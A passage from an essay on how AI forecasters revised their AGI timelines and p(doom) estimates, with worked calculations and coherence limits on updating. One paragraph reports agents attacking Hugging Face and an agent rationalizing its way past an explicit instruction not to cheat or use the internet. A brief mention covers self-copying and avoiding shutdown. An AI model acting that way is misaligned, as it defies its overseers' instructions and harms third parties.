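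Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Then

doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25

and 4.25 × 5 months is about 21 months, which gives May 2028. His actual median was six months earlier, since he also used the fuller model and other evidence.

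The result depends heavily on the inputs. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift in an April survey, and the authors calculated a doubling time of about three and a half months from the company's surveys. Putting those two figures into the same formula gives roughly the end of May 2027, a year earlier. Kokotajlo's doubling time was longer partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The authors also thought Anthropic's employees probably overestimated their uplift. That concern was reasonable, but discounting the employees' estimates turned out to matter a great deal within three months.

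### The November update

On November 5, METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

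This doubling and the fourfold uplift in the April survey measure different things. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving at more than twice the old rate, perhaps two to three times, to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so their labor is only one input into better algorithms. In a simple model that gives labor and experiments equal importance, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, and Cotra estimates that the current speed-up in labor is perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally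 reported about twelve times.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), five days after METR's report. They now focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development considerably. The group's most aggressive forecast in August, Kokotajlo's, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The group named METR's report as the biggest single influence on the update.

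Kokotajlo moved his forecast for SAR earlier by at least about a year. He had expected to wait a little over two years and now expected to wait at most about one. Relative to the time remaining, this was one of the largest changes in his record, although a year looks small beside the changes of 2020.

The authors estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. (This is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.) In forecasts published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

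To see what the surprise implied, they kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate. The median date for SAR in the remaining futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the acceleration between May and November was then less steep than in most of the other matching futures. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

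This filtering is a reasonable way to update, but it relies on the simulations that the authors had thought least likely. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because of a flaw in its structure, the remaining simulations may be wrong about the following year too. The authors looked for explanations and reached no strong conclusion.

The input is also open to doubt. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. Applying the same 80% to 1.4 gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.3.

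Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed with the direction of the update but put SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people should have updated months earlier, since the companies had already been describing this acceleration. The August calculation partly supports him, because Anthropic's survey figures, taken at face value, already pointed to 2027. But the authors had a specific reason to distrust employees' self-reports, and METR's team was the first outside group to check the claim against internal data.

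Cotra had published her own reaction on November 6, after discussing it with Greenblatt and receiving comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The dated entries show that several well-known forecasters changed their forecasts within a week of one another. They were responding to the same report and had read each other's reasoning, so the changes should not be counted as separate confirmations.

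### Greenblatt's record

Greenblatt had longer timelines than Kokotajlo. His record is useful because he often states the milestone and his reasons. During 2025, his median for the full automation of AI research and development moved from about January 2032 to January 2034, and his 25th percentile moved from July 2028 to July 2030. He had to reconstruct the starting figures partly from an old comment. He published the new ones partly to create a record, although he worried about anchoring himself.

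Greenblatt explained the first part of this shift in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), dated August 20. Early in the year he had seen decent arguments that training methods might improve very fast, in which case models might have had time horizons of eight hours by August, but models had not reached that level. He found that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but without the large jump he had been watching for. Assuming a doubling time of 170 days, he calculated that AI would need four more years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

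In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. That fall, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He took the prediction to mean AI that could automate virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote scientific work at most individual companies or laboratories, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would count the prediction as false if AI systems were obviously incapable of any of these at the start of July 2027.

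He mainly argued that the trend in time horizons pointed to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, far short of what Anthropic's date required. He also answered the objection that AI would speed up its own development before then. He thought AI could help engineers a good deal without changing the overall pace of progress much, and that the large speed-up would come at a higher level of ability. METR's estimate of November 2026 is directly relevant to this part of his argument.

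Greenblatt had already begun to revise his forecast by then. In February 2026 he roughly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he refined the numbers in March. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a rise from about 15% to just under 30%, or perhaps 26%. Several new models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he had watched AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years, when the results were easy to check. He had expected the time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it now looked about twenty times as long.

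The same entry gives a median of early 2031 for "AI R&D parity", which an AI company reaches when losing all its human researchers would hurt less than going back to the AI of 2020. Parity is an easier milestone than full automation, which he defines there as the point when losing the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. The two probabilities for the end of 2028 are a better guide to how far he moved than the three-year difference between early 2031 and his earlier date of January 2034, because they refer to roughly the same event.

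The gap between two of his medians can also differ from the median time he expects between those milestones. His medians for parity and TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but he expects the step from one to the other to take only about 1.75 years in the median case if parity arrives before 2035. As in the earlier example of a two-stage model, the medians of successive stages do not simply add up.

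Greenblatt warned that his numbers were unstable and said he had moved noticeably toward later dates in the week before publishing. Differences of a few months between entries may therefore reflect little more than the day he wrote them.

### Cotra's 2020 and 2022 timelines

In 2020 Cotra published a report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She used the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

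Two years later her median was about 2040. She now gave 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and she calculated how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the change. For 2036 the odds had gone from 15:85 to 35:65, so

(35/65) / (15/85) ≈ 3.05

This means she treated what she had learned as about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't. For 2050, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.5. The two medians alone don't show that most of the probability she moved went to the next decade and a half, while her view of the more distant future changed much less.

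The first reason she gave was that she had come to think less capable AI could set off the same transformation. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI development would be enough, because AI built that way could soon take over the rest of science. If AI development needed ten more years at human speed, making it ten times faster would cut that to one.

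She also corrected the original report's estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which was too low by a factor of almost ten.

Cotra's largest error appears to have been in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She started from a study in which the computation needed halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She suspected that this was too fast for transformative AI and lowered it to about 30%. The rate at the frontier turned out to be about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective computing power to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. At the actual rate, a thousandfold increase takes about three years instead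 of about five and a half.

Her report said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, which gave later readers a good idea of which part to check. When John Crox put recent data into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

By early 2026 Cotra's median for AI research parity was early 2030, and in November she wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's finding pointed to superintelligence within a year. These dates are not directly comparable with her earlier dates of 2050 and 2040, because over six years she forecast three different milestones (transformative AI, parity in AI research and superintelligence). A graph joining them would exaggerate or hide part of the change in her views.

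### People who expected a longer wait

Cotra in 2020 and Lifland in 2021 both expected a wait of at least thirty years, and both later moved to much earlier dates. Christiano had also expected slower progress. In a March 2026 statement quoted in Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), he placed current events at around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021, presumably meaning that he had given only about a 10% chance to progress this fast. He now considered timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends. By mid-November, Mowshowitz reports, he expected very rapid progress very soon.

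Comparing the present with a forecaster's old distribution shows how surprised the forecaster should be, which a new median alone does not. The comparison is possible only if the old distribution is still available. One outcome at or beyond the 90th percentile does not by itself show poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster should see such outcomes on about a tenth of questions.

Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, recorded his timelines in January and July 2026. In January he said he would be pretty shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, but that it was imaginable in 2028 and began to feel plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each of these descriptions one year earlier, and he estimated that his timelines had shortened by about a year overall. Because he mostly used words rather than numbers, two readers could easily attach different probabilities to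 "imaginable".

In both months he saw a very real chance that the transition would last until the mid-2030s. His reasons in July included doubt about whether training on tasks with checkable answers would make AI better at messy work, such as running a small business. He also thought that research might become limited by computing power even after AI replaced the researchers, and that by 2030 AI companies would be using such a large share of the world's chips that they could no longer expand by diverting chips from other industries.

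In July, Wiblin withdrew one of his reasons. He had suggested in January that more than half of AI's gains in 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would make further progress increasingly expensive. Redwood Research later found that the cost of successful AI work had stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge, even as the tasks got longer. Wiblin said he no longer expected this cost to hold AI back much in the next few years, though he noted that the finding came from one analysis of one benchmark.

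## Published revisions of the probability of catastrophe

In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan compared his views in the fall of 2018 with those he held about five and a half years later. In 2018, his median date for human-level AI would probably have been between 2050 and 2060. When he wrote the comparison, he thought it would probably arrive by 2035. Although he expected human-level AI sooner, his p(doom) had "substantially decreased". He gave no p(doom) figure for either time.

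People who publish revisions of their p(doom) tend to give only two estimates, and the earlier one is often given from memory. The most useful part is usually the explanation of why they changed their mind.

### Reasons for revising

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left one of the clearer records. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to catastrophe into six premises:

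1. By 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
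5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% overall. In May 2022 he added a note putting his estimate above 10%.

The note gives no reason. Carlsmith supplied one in a later essay on when people should be able to predict their own updates. He had put 65% on somebody developing such systems by 2070, so his 5% implied a conditional risk of

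5% / 65% ≈ 7.7%

If the machines arrived, he would be about 92% confident that this catastrophe would not follow. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence implied. If he kept his 65% probability that the machines would arrive, an overall estimate above 10% meant a probability above 15% that the catastrophe would follow their arrival.

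Carlsmith could have found this mismatch in April 2021 without learning anything new about AI. He grants that worrying evidence from the following year may have justified some of the increase, but he is also content to say that 5% was simply wrong.

Liam, the forum essayist whose estimate rose from 3.38% in June 2025 to 17.42% in 2026, also changed his mind mainly about his own reasoning. In 2025 he had taken comfort from the silence of AI developers and government officials, who should be the first to see danger. A year later he called this politically naive, because people can miss a risk in front of them or see it and carry on. Many insiders had also spoken out by then, including more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who signed a July 2026 statement calling for the US government to help pace AI development.

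Liam's two essays leave out the 8% estimate he reached during the debate recorded in Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He started that debate at about 3%, and the 2026 essay measures his change from 3.38%. His odds rose by a factor of about 2.5 between 3.38% and 8%, and by a factor of about 2.4 between 8% and 17.42%. Unless he lowered his estimate in between, he made two revisions of nearly equal size rather than one large one, and he made the first within an hour or so of argument.

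Other people lowered their estimates because of how governments reacted. In a 2023 forum thread, a participant who was about to join the UK's AI Safety Institute reported going from around 30% to around 25%. This person was mostly unsurprised by GPT-4's abilities but was surprised that governments began to take AI seriously after its release. Another participant's estimate fell for the same reason, but only moderately, because timelines also looked shorter. Chan lowered his estimate partly because he thought governments might slow AI down substantially. He also cited growth in the number of full-time AI safety researchers, from perhaps 20 to somewhere between 300 and 1,000, and had come to think that improvised safety methods with little theory behind them might work on powerful systems.

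The same evidence about how AI systems behave can push people in opposite directions. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is a post by an employee of an AI safety organization about an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The employee had previously scoffed at the idea of an AI breaking out of a lab during an evaluation. But one of the agents had rationalized ignoring an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet, and the employee now regarded serious loss of control as the default path unless society responded. Liam drew some comfort from the same run of incidents. He had feared that AI would go from harmless to unstoppable with no warning, but these incidents were visible warnings, short of catastrophe, and companies and officials were reacting to them. An entry that says only "updated on the Hugging Face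 incident" would therefore not show whether the writer's estimate rose or fell.

Some of these estimates reflect mood. The same employee describes an earlier p(doom) of 5 to 15% as held "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way" and gives no number to replace it. The employee's post says that society will more likely than not leave the default path, which suggests a credence in loss of control below 50%, but inferring more would be a stretch. Young likewise called the move from 5% to about 1% "vibewise", and a commenter replied that the considerations in Young's post didn't clearly add up to a fivefold drop.

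More careful estimates can also shift with mood. Carlsmith reports that on some days he cannot see how things could go well, while on others the whole argument sounds oddly specific. Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher, suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are considering. Someone whose estimate varies between 5% and 15% within a month could easily record 5% one year and 12% the next without having revised their view. Several entries made a few days apart would show how much the estimate varies, but hardly anyone publishes them.

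### Numbers that stayed the same

Scott Alexander kept his p(doom) at 20% in *My AI Opinions* (2026), although he had changed his mind about something that bears on it. He had arrived at the 20% before he considered an international pause in AI development realistic. He now gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree on a well-designed one in time. If a pause removed the danger altogether, his estimate should have dropped to

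0.6 × 20% = 12%

Alexander gives two reasons for not making this change. A pause is more likely in worlds that would have gone fairly well anyway, and it mostly postpones the danger. His true figures with and without the possibility of a pause are probably a few points on either side of 20%, and he rounds both to 20% because numbers like 18% annoy people. He also admits that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. Both reasons are good, but because he rounds, his published number cannot show a change of a few points, which is about the size of the change he thinks he made.

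Geoffrey Hinton's figure has been steady for longer. His all-things-considered estimate in June 2024 was 10 to 20%, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports the same range from a CNN interview in August 2026. Because the 2024 figure included a large adjustment toward other people's views, its stability may reflect their views as much as his own.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Event | Main reason given |
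|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | about 5% (April 2021) | above 10% (May 2022) | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070 | The first figure didn't fit his other beliefs |
| Chan | no number (fall 2018) | "substantially" lower (about early 2024) | Unclear, and he had become less sure himself | More researchers, possible government action, better prospects for simple methods |
| Forum participant | around 30% (undated) | around 25% (2023) | Not stated | Governments took AI seriously |
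| Liam | 3.38% (June 2025) | 17.42% (2026) | Mainly human extinction | Less deference to others |
| Employee in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* | 5–15% (undated) | more worried, no number (2026) | Extinction or serious loss of control | Behavior of AI agents |
| Alexander | 20% (undated) | 20% (2026) | Apparently AI eliminating humanity | Kept despite a likelier pause |
| Hinton | 10–20% (June 2024) | 10–20% (August 2026) | Unclear | No change |

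Only Carlsmith, Liam and Hinton have a number and a date for both entries. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, would have the largest rise in the table. Public lists of p(doom) estimates put him above 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years before. But the 20% seems to be a later recollection, so he is not included.

### Why these series are harder to read than timelines

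A timeline can be tested when its milestone arrives or its date passes, and measures such as the time horizon give some indication before then. If a forecast of extinction comes true, no one will be left to score it. The forecast can be scored if humanity survives, but survival is weak evidence. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2070 and another gives 20%. Both people think survival is more likely than extinction, so if humanity survives, the first person's forecast has done better by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19.

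Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers, or their children, could expect to see his claims confirmed or falsified. The event he forecasts, a permanent loss of human power, is somewhat easier to score than extinction because people could survive it. They might still argue for decades about whether the loss was permanent.

The event itself varies from person to person, and sometimes within one person's estimates. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate the population. If those AIs don't do so, there is a further 30% chance that humanity's potential suffers permanent damage some other way, such as under an abhorrent regime. On the broader definition his risk is

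20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%

He could truthfully give either number as his p(doom). If he gave 20% one year and 44% the next, readers would probably think he had become far more worried.

One reader commented on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that defining a category narrowly excludes some of the risk and lowers the estimate, which can give false reassurance unless the author also states the wider risk. The reader added that some people are generally more optimistic than others, so their absolute numbers are hard to compare. This is a reason to keep a series of estimates. If a person's optimism stays roughly constant, it distorts every entry in the same way, so the change from one entry to the next is more informative than either number alone.

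A person's definition of doom can also shift as they learn more. In 2018, Chan mostly imagined either that a misaligned AI would instantly defeat humanity or that people would live in a utopia of plenty. Later he took many more outcomes seriously, including people misusing AI and an AI keeping scans of human brains because it could trade them for something. Chan gave no probabilities, but to compare an old one with a new one, he would have had to decide whether the brain-scan outcome counts as doom.

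Comparisons in words create a similar difficulty. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was on record in April 2024 as thinking doom less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Scribner quotes him more recently as thinking it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nuclear war is much more likely than a large asteroid impact, so the newer comparison sets a higher upper limit on his estimate. But LeCun could hold both views at once, so the change of comparison is not evidence that he revised his estimate.

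These records come from people who chose to publish them. People have more reason to write a post when their p(doom) has changed than when it hasn't, and a jump in a guest's estimate makes a better title for a debate. Employers also affect what people publish. Chan left out some of his beliefs about AI companies because he didn't want to risk annoying METR without checking with its communications staff.

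Other people avoid forming an estimate at all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes having resisted thinking hard about the subject because of what he might then feel obliged to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. Published revisions therefore give little idea of which way informed opinion as a whole is moving.

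### What discussion does to the number

Experiments avoid part of this selection problem because they record every participant's number before and after, even if it doesn't change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes an attempt to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

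The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points. In odds, the concerned group's median fell from about 330 times the skeptics' to about 210 times. Many participants said that the arguments they heard during the project were not what had changed their numbers.

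Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best should, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, while years without one would reassure the concerned group. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

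The two groups disagreed much less about some other questions. They gave probabilities of 90% and 88% that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about speed, and someone who knew only the 0.12% figure would have greatly overestimated how safe the skeptics thought AI was.

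*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports larger shifts in a different group, the audience at a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

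Respondents' average probability of human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the answers are higher than unconditional ones would be. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift because people chose from seven ranges and the middle person moved up by only one.

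| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The last row covers only two people, so it is little evidence that experts become less worried. The overall pattern is better supported and fits the adversarial collaboration, where people who already knew the subject well barely changed their estimates in eight weeks. Before the event, familiarity had no clear relationship with how high people's estimates were, so lower starting estimates don't explain why newcomers moved more.

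The Harvard result probably overstates how much attendees' beliefs changed. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they answered again just after hearing a speaker argue for one side, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody asked them again a month later. Anyone keeping a log could record an estimate before a persuasive talk, right after it and again some weeks later, to see how much of the change lasted.

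### The September 2026 dispute

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote the same day that no other human activity was as dangerous. Scribner reported the next day that such warnings were entering the mainstream.

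Hubinger's statement is a better entry than most because it names an event that needs little definition and a deadline of about September 2036. But "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%, and, like Amodei's 25%, the figure came without an earlier one to compare it with. His critics focused more on whether he should have given a number at all than on whether 10% was the right one.

The programmer Bryan Cantrill called it irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number itself. He argued that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will take it for an expert estimate, but no one has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic had earlier outbreaks to study. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure,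 added that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that knowing a lot about alignment doesn't make someone an expert on biology, government or how complex systems fail. He wanted researchers to explain the dangers and leave out the made-up probability.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) asks what such forecasts are for. He notes that people make predictions for many purposes besides seeing the future, such as small talk, attention and reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that had come true. Even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. Harford describes a mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone with a correct p(doom)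 would still have to work out which dangers to guard against, and Harford doubts that exchanging these numbers is a good way to start that discussion.

Hinton, who gives a number himself, accepts much of this. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In a later BBC interview he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Isaac King, a member of the AI safety community, had argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that the term is ambiguous, persuades few outsiders and mostly signals group membership.

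The main reply is that people act on probabilities whether or not they state them. Carlsmith wrote in his 2021 report that someone who tries to influence the future is often betting on how it will go, even without an explicit forecast. Anthropic's researchers, a government that declines to regulate them and a reader who dismisses the subject all rely on some idea of how large the risk is. Gold's objection that there is no data applies equally to the belief that the risk is negligible.

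Stating the number also makes disagreement visible, so people can ask why estimates differ. Gold writes that AI "poses serious risks", which people who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and at 50% could both accept. Hubinger's figure can be compared with others. Harford's column reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Killing everyone by 2036 would be one way for that to happen, yet Hubinger's probability for this narrower event is at least twice the forecasters' for the wider one, so they can't both be right.

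Gold grants that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs, so the disagreement is narrower than his post's title suggests. His strongest point is about how an audience interprets a number from someone with a senior job title. Labeling the number a personal guess, as Hinton does, only partly helps if headlines drop the label. This is a reason to be careful in public, but it is a weak objection to a private log, whose only reader knows exactly how much evidence was behind the number. Harford's point about Babson even favors keeping a complete dated record, which makes it harder to advertise only the successes.

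A third option is to record more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. For example, if only three faces of a die are visible, one marked with a star and two blank, the evidence for a star covers 1/6 of the die, the evidence against covers 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is unknown. Someone who counts only the visible faces would give a star a probability of 1/3, which conceals how much of the die is hidden.

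Lohn proposes describing AI risk with three quantities: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert's 25% might stand for 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or for 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 unknown, since 0.001 is a quarter of the 0.004 total evidence. An expert could learn an enormous amount over ten years, moving from the second state to the first, and still publish 25% every time.

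Lohn's three quantities would therefore show a kind of change that p(doom) misses. But they are still judgments, so Gold could object to them too. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty also has to decide how dangerous to consider the unknown 0.996, and that judgment is very like a probability.

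## Testing whether a series of updates is coherent

It is too early to score anyone's p(doom) for accuracy, but one can already check whether a person's successive estimates are coherent. A series is coherent if someone could have produced it by starting with one set of probabilities and updating them on new evidence by the rules of probability. Coherence is a much weaker standard than accuracy, since a badly misinformed person can be coherent.

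### Today's credence as an average

Suppose a person expects to learn next year whether some claim A is true. The rules of probability require that

P(doom) = P(A) × P(doom if A) + P(not A) × P(doom if not A)

When a coherent person learns whether A is true, their credence in doom becomes the one they previously assigned to doom given that result. Today's credence must therefore equal the average of the credences they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is. The same is true for any number of possible findings, and mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

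Carlsmith applied the rule to AI risk in his essay on predictable updates, which he wrote when GPT-6 was still a distant prospect. Imagine someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and whose p(doom) would be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their p(doom) today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But the same person, asked today, might well say 10%, because the model is an abstraction and their fear will come only when they use it. In principle, this mistake could cost them money. Suppose they now think doom would be 20% likely given a scary GPT-6. They agree that, if the model does turn out scary, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. When the model arrives, their credence jumps to 50%, and they have to hand over for $30 a ticket they value at $50. (Collecting on the ticket would be another matter.)

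Carlsmith had seen many people grow more worried with each new model, and he had caught himself making similar mistakes. When researchers put 25 AI agents in a small simulated town, he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like that, so it should hardly have changed his belief.

### Predictable directions

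The rule requires only that the expected change in credence be zero, so a person can still predict which way their credence will probably move. The person at 42% thinks there is an 80% chance that their credence will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, which averages out to no change.

People should usually expect new evidence to move them toward what they already believe. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise their credence to 100%. Likewise, someone with a p(doom) of 5% should usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in.

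There are exceptions, one of which Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so after one mile. They should be 80% sure that they will see no sign and that their credence in dying will rise to 10%, even though they think they will probably live.

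Many views about AI have this structure. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was 5%. Learning only that dangerously capable systems were definitely coming would have raised it to about 7.7%. He could have predicted a rise of that size, but not a doubling.

### Limits on growth

The rule also limits how likely a large increase in credence can be. Suppose somebody's credence is 5%, and let q be the chance that it will later be 10% or more. Those cases contribute at least q × 10% to the average future credence, and the remaining cases contribute at least zero. The average must be 5%, so q can be at most 50%.

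In general, a person should assign a probability of at most 1/k to their credence ever growing by a factor of k, which means at most 50% for doubling and at most 10% for growing tenfold. This limit holds however long the log runs, because the person could plan to close the log on the first day the number doubles, and the rule would still apply to that last entry.

These limits matter most for people with extreme views. Carlsmith considers a skeptic who puts p(doom) at one in five million. This skeptic should see at most a one in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. If an impressive new model would raise it that far, they must have thought such a model almost impossible. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

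If someone gave a finding probability q, learning it can coherently multiply their credence in anything else by at most 1/q. For example, if they were 80% sure that the next model would be as good as it turned out to be, seeing it can raise their p(doom) from 10% to at most 12.5%.

Published revisions rarely break these limits clearly. Liam's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, a factor of 5.2, and he should have given a rise that large at most a 19% chance beforehand. Events with a 19% chance happen often, and people are more likely to publish a revision after a large change, so one jump is weak evidence of incoherence.

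Repeated reversals are stronger evidence of incoherence. A coherent person who puts the probability of doom at 20% can assign at most a two-thirds chance to their estimate ever reaching 30%. From 30%, the chance of returning to 20% is at most seven eighths, because their credence that doom won't happen would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore less than half a percent.

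### Movement and uncertainty

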